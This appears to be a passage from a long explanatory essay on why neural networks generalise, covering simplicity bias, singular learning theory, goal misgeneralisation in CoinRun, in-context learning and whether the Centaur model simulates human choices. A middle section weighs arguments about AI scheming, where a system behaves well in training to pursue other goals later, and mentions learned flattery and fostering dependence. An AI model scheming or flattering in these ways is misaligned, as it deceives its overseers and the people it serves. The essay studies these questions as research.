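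This is good evidence that the bias causes the generalisation, because the researchers varied the strength of the bias while keeping the layers and the training method the same. An earlier version of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), found the same pattern with small sets of photographs and handwritten digits. It also says that the full question of why deep networks generalise remains open, and that much of the progress of large models probably comes from biases other than simplicity.

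The theory predicts that a network will do well where the true function is simple, and that it will often leave out complications it doesn't need to fit the training data. With the stronger bias, the function the networks learned most often was simpler than the target. Human behaviour can depend on context in complicated ways, as Peterson and colleagues found for gambles, and a network with a strong simplicity bias may miss this dependence in situations outside its data.

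The preference for simple functions that protects a network from memorising noise can also lead it to learn a shortcut instead of the right rule. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if a simple solution to a hard problem passes a held-out test, it probably relies on superficial features that will fail on somewhat different data. It proposes using a small network to flag likely shortcuts, because even a small network can probably learn them.

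### Gradient descent or architecture

The simplicity bias in the Boolean test was present before training, in how the network's architecture maps weights to functions. If architecture is the main source of the bias, the training method should matter little. Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which gradient descent was roughly as likely to find any given function as random sampling of weights was. Others, including Vardi, credit gradient descent itself.

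One way to separate the two explanations is guess and check, which draws random weights until a set fits the training data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier sets of experiments that disagree. In the first, guess and check generalised as well as gradient descent. Researchers running the second set pointed to confounding factors in the first and found that guess and check generalised worse, especially in wide networks, which have many units in each layer.

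Alexander and colleagues studied a problem simple enough to prove results about: reconstructing a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. The table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all its entries. For example, suppose the table holds film ratings, and each rating is a number for the person multiplied by a number for the film. If Ann rates two films 2 and 4, and Ben rates the first one 3, Ben must rate the second 6. The network represents the whole table as a product of several tables of weights, one for each layer.

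Guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the data, provably generalises worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. Roughly, the entries of a table made from very wide random layers are almost independent, so matching some of them gives no information about the rest. For networks without nonlinear steps, guess and check provably generalises better as layers are added, until it is perfect. A product of many random tables is close to the simplest kind of table, so most of the tables that match the data are already simple. In experiments, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth tested.

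The result shows that some networks need gradient descent to generalise, but it applies directly only to this simplified problem. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that another kind of network doesn't need it. For that kind, a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute, so random search tends to find simple functions. Changing the architecture or training method could therefore change predictions about behaviour in new situations, even when the fit stays the same.

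### Soft preferences

Wilson thinks researchers don't need a new theory to explain this, because a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for some functions over others, is enough. The earlier limit on the error rate can account for such a preference if we replace ln H with ln(1/P), where P is the probability the learner gives a function before seeing any data. With 64 training cases, a function that had a probability of one in 1,024 has an error limit of 16 per cent, no matter how many other functions the learner could have chosen.

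This account predicts that double descent and benign overfitting should appear in any flexible model with a suitable preference, and the examples above are consistent with that. It also explains how one network can memorise random labels and learn real ones. But it doesn't identify which preference a given network has or explain why that preference suits the data. Ebtekar and colleagues make this objection in general terms. A method can guarantee that it will fit the training data or that its training error will be close to its held-out error, but not both unless its bias suits the problem.

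### A preference for short programs

Ebtekar and colleagues start from Solomonoff induction to propose their own candidate for the right preference. This idealised method considers every possible computer program as a predictor. A program of ℓ bits has an initial weight of about 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs get more. Each program then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data.

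If a 100-bit program predicts a sequence well, the method's total negative log-likelihood on that sequence is guaranteed to be at most 100 bits (69 nats) higher than the program's, however long the sequence is. Over a million choices, that averages less than 0.0001 nats per choice.

How short a description is depends on the programming language, and any preference counts as a preference for short descriptions in some language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the programs access to all the information the learner already has. For example, a computer with an internet connection needs only a short instruction to fetch the full text of *Hamlet*. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than this version of the method only if its code contains further information about the data.

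No computer can run Solomonoff induction in full, so the claim about real systems is that frontier AI models roughly approximate it. The evidence for this is suggestive. Some researchers have argued that language models learn from examples in their input in a way that resembles Solomonoff induction, and others have trained networks to approximate it using data from randomly generated programs. Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and leave open whether networks favour all short programs and what this would mean for practical training methods. They also name several philosophers and computer scientists who dispute that Solomonoff induction is the right standard.

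Even a perfect version would leave much of the worry in place. Suppose the program that describes how people really choose is 100 bits long, another is 90 bits long, and the two agree on every situation in the data. The shorter one then has about 1,024 times as much weight, and a million more recorded choices of the same kind won't change that ratio. When a new kind of situation comes up where they disagree, the method will at first follow the wrong program. Each surprise reduces that program's weight, so the method will recover after a few, and the guarantee still holds. But the guarantee limits the total error over time, which isn't enough for someone who has to rely on the first prediction in a new situation.

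### How far the evidence reaches

Most of this evidence concerns in-distribution cases. Mingard and colleagues drew their test inputs from the same set of 128 as their training inputs, and double descent is a pattern in held-out error. Alexander and colleagues went somewhat further by scoring their networks on measurements that the training data left completely undetermined. But they assumed that the true table had low rank, and gradient descent tends to find low-rank tables.

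Given these explanations, we can't infer that training is likely to find a bad function just because many bad functions fit the data. However, McCoy and colleagues' 100 networks still disagreed widely on some kinds of new sentence, despite a general preference for simple functions.

### Counting arguments and the record of deep learning

The best-known version of this dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue other goals later. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith sets out a counting argument for expecting scheming. Many different goals could lead a capable system to scheme, and so to behave well in training, but a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to behave as well. There are therefore more ways to end up with a schemer. In the strict version of the argument, it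 follows that training will produce a schemer, other things equal. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, in which it follows only that the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would have predicted that neural networks always overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the examples has about 430 million digits. The share of those functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute, yet the network learned to add numbers it had not seen.

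Networks generalise even though they can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data. Belrose and Pope point to an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to learn such functions. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training set but scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing gets 50. Many of them had weights close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5 per cent, so ordinary training avoids these bad solutions even when they are nearby.

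They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. Its answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole disc.

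Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their comparison shows that "training will probably find a bad function" doesn't follow from "most functions that fit are bad" alone. But their low probability also depends on the premise that training favours systems that don't scheme, and success at addition is weak evidence for that. A schemer would do well on the training data and on held-out data from the same source, so a bias towards good held-out performance doesn't make schemers less likely.

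They also cite work in which performance on the training data predicted performance on fairly different test sets, across many tasks and kinds of network. This bears more directly on new situations, but it compares networks of widely varying quality. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers all had almost the same score, and their scores hardly predicted how well they did on altered photographs. Both findings can be true, because a much better network is usually better in other settings too. But when two networks have about the same score, it doesn't show which will do better elsewhere.

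Belrose and Pope accept part of this. In their view, an AI system's goals are only a way of describing patterns in its behaviour, which it learns from patterns in the training data. They call it an open question which of those patterns will have more influence in different out-of-distribution situations. This question is close to the original worry, but it doesn't refer to goals.

### Whether one failure of counting discredits the rest

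Carlsmith replied that the fact that networks avoid overfitting need not settle anything about their other properties. Suppose Bob lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing else about Bob should think it fairly likely that he ate at a Chinese restaurant on Saturday. Suppose the city also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob played golf last week. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but that gives us little reason to stop using counts to guess where he eats.

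The analogy works only if Bob's taste in food has little to do with his taste in leisure. The same training process determines both whether a network overfits and what goals it acquires, so a failed prediction about overfitting is some evidence about goals. Carlsmith accepts that such evidence could exist, but asks what it shows about the kinds of systems training favours. If training favours systems that behave consistently in training and in tests, a schemer may qualify, since it pursues the same goal in both. If training favours simple systems, we still need to show that schemers are more complex.

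*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* treats a count as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the counted possibilities are from how training actually works. In the discussion below the article, its author gives the example of animals with legs. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs. Nobody knows whether training selects for good behaviour in a similarly dependable way.

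### Counting programs instead of functions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted programs or settings of a network's weights. Training sets the weights, and many settings can compute the same function. Simple functions have more such settings, so either count would have predicted generalisation.

If every program is exactly 20 bits long, a function that needs only 8 bits leaves 12 free. Those 12 can take any value without changing the result, so 4,096 programs compute the function. A function that needs 18 bits leaves 2 free, so only four programs compute it. A program picked at random is therefore about a thousand times as likely to compute the first function as the second. Mingard and colleagues found the same relation between simplicity and probability in untrained networks.

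The objection shows that counting arguments don't all predict overfitting, but it also makes the argument for scheming harder to complete. Supporters of that argument would have to estimate how many weight settings in a real network lead to each kind of goal, and nobody knows how to do that. One comment on Belrose and Pope's essay gives a general reason to expect many schemers, because "pursue some goal, whatever it may be" takes less to specify than "pursue helpfulness". But a schemer must also work out what its trainers want and keep this separate from its own aims, which takes extra computation. If training favours quick computations as well as short programs, the simpler specification makes schemers more likely and the extra computation makes them less likely.

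Carlsmith complains that discussions of this question are often vague about what "simple" means and how training would select for it. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm, while Mingard and colleagues measure it by how well a list of answers compresses. A goal with a short description could still produce behaviour that needs a long description, so evidence about one kind of simplicity doesn't automatically apply to the other.

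### Competence and intended values

Some researchers accept that networks favour simple functions but argue that this does more to make them competent than to give them the values developers intend. Almost any task rewards better reasoning, so even badly designed training tends to make a system more capable. Good values improve the training score only if the data reward them accurately. If human raters prefer flattering answers, for instance, the function that best fits their ratings will include some flattery, and a preference for simplicity won't remove it.

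A system can also correct mistakes that make it less competent. Suppose it learns from a quirk in its data that logarithms usually start with the digit 2. If it uses this rule to design a bridge and the bridge fails in simulation, it has a reason to look for the mistake. But if it has learned to make people depend on it, nothing in the physical world conflicts with that aim. The system would try to change the aim only if it already had a stronger aim that conflicted with it.

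This argument is stronger than the counting argument in one respect, because it needs no assumption about how many goals there are. When the training data reward the wrong behaviour, the intended function doesn't fit them best, so explaining how training selects among the best fits doesn't help. The argument is also consistent with a few observed cases, such as an agent that became skilled at a video game but learned to run right instead of collecting the coin.

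The worry is weaker where the data are mostly accurate and the intended behaviour is easy to specify in terms the network has already learned. A language model learns a great deal about human values from ordinary text, so a little further training may be enough to make it act on them. Assistants also follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training, so intended behaviour can spread well beyond the examples. We cannot infer from this how an assistant will behave when the raters' mistakes and the developers' intentions lead to different actions.

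A network that predicts human choices can also get better at a task without getting better at predicting people's mistakes on it. In a similar case, larger language models predicted text better than smaller ones did, but predicted reading times worse.

### Imperfect generalisation and serious failure

In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith, by then at the AI company Anthropic, questioned a later step in the argument. He granted that AI systems may well have strange motives and behave strangely on some out-of-distribution inputs, but argued that this doesn't mean they will do so on the inputs that matter, or in ways that lead to catastrophe. For example, image classifiers can mistake a slightly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still work acceptably on many kinds of new photograph.

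Likewise, a model of human behaviour that mispredicts people's choices in a game with a thousand buttons may still be useful if no one intends to build such a game. Whether its errors matter depends on how they are distributed across the situations in which people will use its predictions, and on how serious each error is. The four-step argument establishes only that the fit leaves some uncertainty, so it can't by itself show that the uncertainty is dangerous.

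Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a reason for confidence. He expects that at some point an AI system will have its first real chance to do irreversible harm, and that it will then have to behave well enough in a situation unlike any earlier test. He also agreed with a questioner that errors become more worrying when a system searches through many options.

Suppose a network badly overestimates how much people will like one option in 10,000. Someone who asks it about a few ordinary options will probably never notice. But if a system scores 10,000 random options and chooses the one with the highest predicted rating, there is a 63 per cent chance that they include at least one of these overrated options, and the system is then likely to choose it.

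## When more data changes behaviour in unfamiliar situations

In the snack task, if people respond to the light, they would repeat a press after the green light alone 73 per cent of the time. If they respond to the snack, they would do so half the time. About 40 trials with the green light alone would typically give odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the correct explanation, whereas trials with the light and snack together give no evidence either way.

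Many real datasets fall between these extremes. Two solutions may disagree in a few of the situations the source supplies, so more data of the same kind eventually distinguish them. How much data this takes depends on how often the solutions disagree and how strongly the learning method is initially biased towards one of them.

### More data of the same kind

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues work this out with singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which never settles on a single set of weights. It starts with a probability for every possible set and raises the probability of the sets that predict the data well. After n records, the total probability near a solution is roughly proportional to e^(−score), where

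score = n × L + λ × ln n

L is the solution's average negative log-likelihood, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. The solution with the lower score wins.

The second term arises because n records are only enough to distinguish average losses that differ by more than about 1/n. Weights near a solution therefore keep a substantial probability if their loss is within 1/n of the solution's. The region containing these weights shrinks as n grows, and λ measures how fast. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and moving it away from the solution at w = 0 adds w² to the loss. The region then runs from −1/√n to 1/√n, so λ is 1/2. If the added loss is w⁴, the region shrinks more slowly and λ is 1/4. With 10,000 records, the region is 0.02 wide in the first case and 0.2 wide in the second. A solution whose weights can change more without raising the loss much has a lower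 λ and keeps more of the probability.

Suppose that a simple solution has a loss 0.01 nats per record higher than a complex one, but its λ is 50 lower. The complex solution becomes more probable once 0.01 × n exceeds 50 × ln n, near n = 54,500. The change is abrupt. With 50,000 records the simple solution is more than 10^17 times as probable, but with 60,000 the complex solution is more than 10^21 times as probable.

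If the complex solution is the intended one, a developer with 50,000 records gets the wrong behaviour even though the intended behaviour fits the data best. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about this case because human values may be complicated and a simpler substitute may fit the data nearly as well.

The gap of 0.01 nats could arise if the two solutions disagree on one record in a hundred and the simple solution's loss is 1 nat higher on each of those records. The next table keeps that 1-nat difference and the difference in λ fixed, and varies how often the two solutions disagree.

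| Share of records on which they disagree | Average gap (nats) | Records needed for the complex solution to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 4,170 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 54,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 671,000 |
| None | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the simple solution's lead is 50 × ln n, so it grows from 461 at 10,000 records to 691 at a million. Each new record rules out more of the weights around the complex solution than around the simple one. More data of the same kind can therefore make the learner's prediction for an unrecorded situation more definite without making it more accurate.

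### Limits of the theory

The formula is an approximation for large n that leaves out smaller terms, and it is unclear how well it holds for datasets of realistic size. It also describes Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path through the weights and may never reach the most probable region.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this and point to an experiment in which gradient descent behaved similarly. Transformers learning small regression problems first approached a simple solution that generalised to new problems, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training problems. More training steps seemed to have the same effect as a larger n. In this case, the simple solution worked better outside the training data.

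*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that λ measures how freely the weights can vary around a solution, rather than simplicity in the ordinary sense. That freedom depends on how the network turns weights into functions. The essay argues that, under one way of writing curves, x⁴ has a lower λ than more natural curves through the same point. It adds that the theory's main results concern unlimited data, while the puzzle is why networks generalise from limited data.

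Daniel Murfet, who later co-wrote *You Are What You Eat*, replied that he was unsure about this example but agreed that such examples exist. He also agreed that the theory doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular, among flexible models, generalise well, and sees its value in explaining abrupt changes during training. The critic thinks that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks.

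The objection matters for predicting which solution training will produce, but it doesn't affect the last row of the table, where the data support both solutions equally.

### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin at the right end. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they need. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, reports that with enough levels and training time, agents learn to play nearly perfectly on all levels of this kind.

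In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and rewarded it only for reaching a coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still played competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

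A success rate can hide the problem, because the coin often lies in the path of an agent that simply moves right. The follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A baseline that only chose at random among three rightward moves got it in about 55.5 per cent.

The 100,000 training levels varied a great deal in layout, but layout has no bearing on whether the agent should run right or fetch the coin. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Random placement in just 2 per cent of levels greatly improved behaviour when the coin was moved, and higher shares helped more. The new positions don't have to cover the whole level. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level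 learned to fetch coins from anywhere.

A little variety helped less in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually made the region larger. The agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere but kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable guide. So rival solutions may persist for some time after the data begin to count against them, as the formula would suggest. The formula doesn't apply directly here, because these agents learn from rewards and their own actions determine which situations they see.

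Researchers can also use new situations to test which of several solutions an agent has learned. Ordinary CoinRun levels end at a wall, so an agent that has learned to run right behaves the same as one that has learned to run to the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training hadn't determined whether colour or shape should count, so either choice would be a mistake only if the developer had intended the other.

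### How many kinds of task are enough

In CoinRun, the researchers knew which feature to vary. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead studied the effect of increasing the number of different tasks in the training data, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

Each task has a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An input x is another list of eight numbers, and the output is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and x, plus noise. A transformer receives up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each output from the examples before it. To do well, it must work out the task from the examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

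The training data contained M different lists w, with fresh inputs and noise every time. The best strategy for these data is to memorise the M lists and find the one that matches the examples. For new lists, the best strategy is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates w directly from the examples and favours values near zero. Raventós and colleagues could calculate both strategies' predictions exactly and compare them with the transformer's.

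| Training tasks (M) | Performance on new tasks | Effect of more data from the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 64 | Poor, like the memorising strategy | Moves towards memorising |
| About 64 to 16,384 | Better than memorising | Moves towards memorising |
| 32,768 or more | Close to the best possible | Moves towards ridge regression |

When the number of training tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, more data from the same tasks made the transformer behave less like the strategy that works on new ones. Above the threshold, more data had the opposite effect, even though memorising the training tasks would still have given a lower training error. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold whether they added data with larger batches or with more training steps.

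Larger networks sometimes needed more variety in their training tasks. A transformer with four layers instead of eight, and half the width, had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network has more room to memorise. The threshold also rose with the difficulty of the problem, roughly doubling when the hidden list doubled in length. This increase is modest compared with the growth in the number of meaningfully different lists, which is exponential in their length.

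*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same two strategies in transformers trained on three kinds of problem. In one, the network is shown balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next. It can memorise the urns from training and work out which one the balls come from, or it can count the colours so far, which also works for a new urn. When the number of training urns was intermediate, the transformer first counted colours, then switched to recognising urns. Longer training therefore improved its predictions for familiar urns but worsened them for new ones.

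Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch by a trade-off similar to the one in singular learning theory. Memorising predicts the training data better but is more complex, so networks switch to it only after enough training. In their model, the time until the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. A network with very many tasks might therefore never memorise them, or might only need longer training than anyone has tried. Raventós and colleagues trained their small transformers four times as long and saw no change in the threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that the limit is real. In its experiments, networks could memorise only some of the tasks once there were more than about 256, and a straight-line extrapolation suggests that they would memorise none beyond about 5,000.

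The new tasks in these experiments have the same form as the old ones. A transformer that has learned ridge regression can handle any list w, but these experiments give no evidence that it could handle an output that is a nonlinear function of x. The threshold also doesn't carry over directly to language or to collections of experiments such as Psych-101. For language, Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks.

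Some evidence suggests that variety also helps in richer settings. The essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes a study of language models trained on text that lacked a certain grammatical construction. The models generalised to it from related constructions, and generalised better when the related constructions had appeared with more varied words. In another study, agents that learned instructions in an interactive three-dimensional world followed new combinations of words perfectly, while agents that learned from still images did less well. The essay argues that small, artificial problems can mislead researchers about how systems with broad experience generalise, which is a fair caution about CoinRun and the regression tasks.

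### Accuracy on the line

The strongest evidence that in-distribution fit predicts performance elsewhere comes mainly from image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training source against its accuracy on data from a different source. After a standard transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, the points often fell close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

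| Training data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A new collection assembled in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, other models | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

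Models could be much less accurate on the new data, but usually by a predictable amount. When Miller and colleagues trained on anything from 1 to 80 per cent of CIFAR-10, or stopped training at different points, the models moved along the same line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the new data. In these cases, more data of the same kind reliably improved performance on unfamiliar data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that language models with better in-domain performance also tend to do better out of domain, and it subtracts this effect before checking whether success on one unfamiliar test goes with success on another.

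The result is evidence against being pessimistic about every unfamiliar situation. But Miller and colleagues could fit each line only because they had labelled data from the new source, which someone facing a new situation doesn't have.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to their own result. In one, the task was to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

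### When the line breaks

Later work has looked at when the line fails. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to reverse it, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse elsewhere. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the popular tests could not have revealed a reliance on misleading cues, because the cues stay about as useful in the new data as in the old. It derives the conditions under which a change of data would expose such reliance, and shows that the line disappears when these conditions hold. CoinRun levels with new layouts but the coin still on the right would not expose it.

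An average can also hide cases where the relationship is reversed. Suppose model A is 70 per cent accurate in-distribution and model B is 90 per cent accurate. In some new data, 70 per cent of the cases are ordinary, and on these A scores 65 per cent and B scores 85 per cent. On the other 30 per cent of cases, A scores 60 per cent and B scores only 40 per cent. B still scores higher overall, at 71.5 per cent to A's 63.5 per cent, although it does much worse on that 30 per cent.

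Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard datasets for large subsets of new cases on which models with better in-distribution accuracy did worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new cases each model got right.

| New data | Largest reversed subset found (share of the new data) |
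|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 77% |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 47% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 41% |
| Wildlife photographs from another location | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 on all the new data and −0.60 on the subset. A search like this could produce a reversal by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models that weren't used in the search. The reversal remained, though it was weaker when the two groups of models had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The cases that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the selected subsets aren't just collections of hard cases.

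Knowing that these subsets exist is less useful than knowing in advance which cases belong to them. The X-ray subset had more patients with certain conditions of the tissue around the lungs, but when Salaudeen and colleagues used AI models to describe the photographic subsets, the results were inconsistent.

Models that learn from both images and text, and that had no specific training on these datasets, showed no reversal. Their accuracies on the two kinds of data correlated at 0.62 or higher. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against treating this as evidence for very broad training, because the datasets are public and the models may have already trained on them, in which case neither kind of data was new. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites a similar finding from *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), that large models often appear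 to succeed in new domains because their training data included those domains. Users still benefit from such success, but it gives little indication of how a model will behave in situations its training data didn't cover.

All these studies count correct answers, but a model of human behaviour should also make the mistakes that people make. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and vision models on increasingly distorted images. On nearly normal images, the models were usually more accurate than people. As the distortion grew, the models became less accurate and their errors generally matched people's less closely. With moderate distortion, people agreed with one another about which images were hard more than the models agreed with people.

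Better fit also doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise unfamiliar inputs and warn its users about them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers and found that detection of unfamiliar images improved as in-distribution accuracy rose to about 76 per cent, then got worse as accuracy rose further.

### Choosing which data to add

More data from the same source reduce the uncertainty about an unfamiliar situation if the source contains cases on which the rival solutions disagree, though this may take many records if such cases are rare. Otherwise, more data will at best improve skills that the solutions share, as when a better-trained CoinRun agent dies less often but still heads to the wrong place.

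New kinds of data change behaviour faster, but only for the differences they include. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had considered that the agent might have learned to run right instead of fetching it. When nobody has thought of the alternative, a developer can only vary the data as much as possible and hope that the variation includes the feature that matters. Raventós and colleagues' transformers needed tens of thousands of tasks for this, even though the tasks all had the same form. An agent that has learned to fetch yellow coins from anywhere has still seen only yellow coins, so training it on more random positions would not determine what it does when the coin is red.

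## Whether a model that predicts people has learned how they choose

Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on 160 psychological experiments, predicts people's next choices better than almost all the formulas that psychologists devised for those experiments. Binz and colleagues also make the stronger claims that it can stand in for human participants and is a step towards a general theory of the mind. A model predicts behaviour if it gives a high probability to what a person does next, given the record so far. It simulates behaviour if it produces whole sessions like people's without being given that record. It shares people's mechanism if it arrives at its choices by the same kind of process. Critics rarely deny that Centaur predicts well on familiar experiments, but they dispute whether it can simulate people and whether psychologists can learn anything from it about how people choose.

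### Predicting the next press and playing alone

In a prediction test, each new prediction starts from what the person really did, so the model is corrected after every trial. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a reversal task to show how much this correction can hide. In the task, one of two buttons pays off more often until the two swap without warning. A rule that repeats the last press predicts most of a person's presses, since people mostly stay with the better button. But the rule ignores rewards, so it cannot respond to the swap when it makes the choices itself.

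Suppose the left button pays 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent, and they swap after trial 50. A person presses left for 55 trials, notices the change, and presses right for the other 45. Of the 99 presses after the first, 98 repeat the previous one. A rule that repeats the last press with probability 98/99 has an average misfit of 0.056 nats, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Another rule uses the rewards to estimate which button is better and gives that button a probability of 0.8. To keep the example simple, assume its estimate switches at the same moment as the person does. Its average misfit is −ln 0.8, or 0.223 nats, about four times that of the repeating rule.

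Both rules then make their own presses, with the repeating rule starting on a random button. The figures for the rules are averages over many runs.

| Player | Misfit on the person (nats) | Left presses before the swap | Left presses after the swap | Rewards in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | – | 100% | 10% | 77 |
| Repeat the last press | 0.056 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Follow the rewards | 0.223 | 80% | 26% | 66 |

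More than a third of the repeating rule's runs never change buttons, and a run that does change is as likely to do so at trial 20 as at trial 56. The repeating rule is a much worse simulator of the person than the other rule, even though it predicts the person better.

This couldn't happen if the predictions were perfect. The probability of a session is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so a model with exactly the right probabilities after every possible history would also generate the right sessions. An imperfect model's small errors add up over a session. A model whose misfit is 0.05 nats per choice above the floor is 5 nats above it over 100 choices, so it typically makes a human session about 150 times less probable than it really is. A held-out score also covers only the histories that people produced. When a model plays alone, a few choices unlike a person's can leave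 it continuing from a history unlike any in its training data.

### Centaur's simulated sessions

Binz and colleagues call this kind of simulation a much stronger test than prediction, and they ran it on three tasks. In two, Centaur earned about as many points as people or produced a similar mixture of strategies. In the third, participants predict moves made in economic games by either people or artificial agents whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur predicted the human moves correctly 64 per cent of the time and the artificial ones 35 per cent. The human participants in the original study had also found people easier to predict.

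Namazova and colleagues also used three tasks, but they tested more specifically whether Centaur's sessions contain the effect that each task was designed to reveal.

For the reversal task they generated the "participants" from a standard learning formula, the Rescorla–Wagner model. After each press, the learner updates its estimate V of that button's value by

V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise, and α, the learning rate, was 0.5. Both estimates start at 0.5, so one reward raises the pressed button's value to 0.75. With the settings Namazova and colleagues used, the learner then presses that button again with a probability of 0.65.

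Centaur predicted this learner's presses better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted only weakly after the swap. In some runs it pressed the same button almost from start to finish, and in others it pressed each button about half the time. Llama's own sessions came closer to the learner's. No person took part in this version of the task, and real people may repeat their choices more than the formula does, so Centaur could differ from the formula and still match people. The runs that never adapted are harder to explain this way, because people do reverse their choices within several trials of such a swap.

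The horizon task, which was in Centaur's training data, tests whether people explore more when they have time to use what they learn. The experimenter dictates the first four choices between two slot machines, and the player then gets either one free choice or six. People with six free choices are more willing to try the machine that looks worse so far. Centaur predicted real participants' choices about as well as the learning formula did. But when Centaur played the task itself, it didn't explore more when it had six free choices, and its share of good choices didn't rise over those six trials as people's did.

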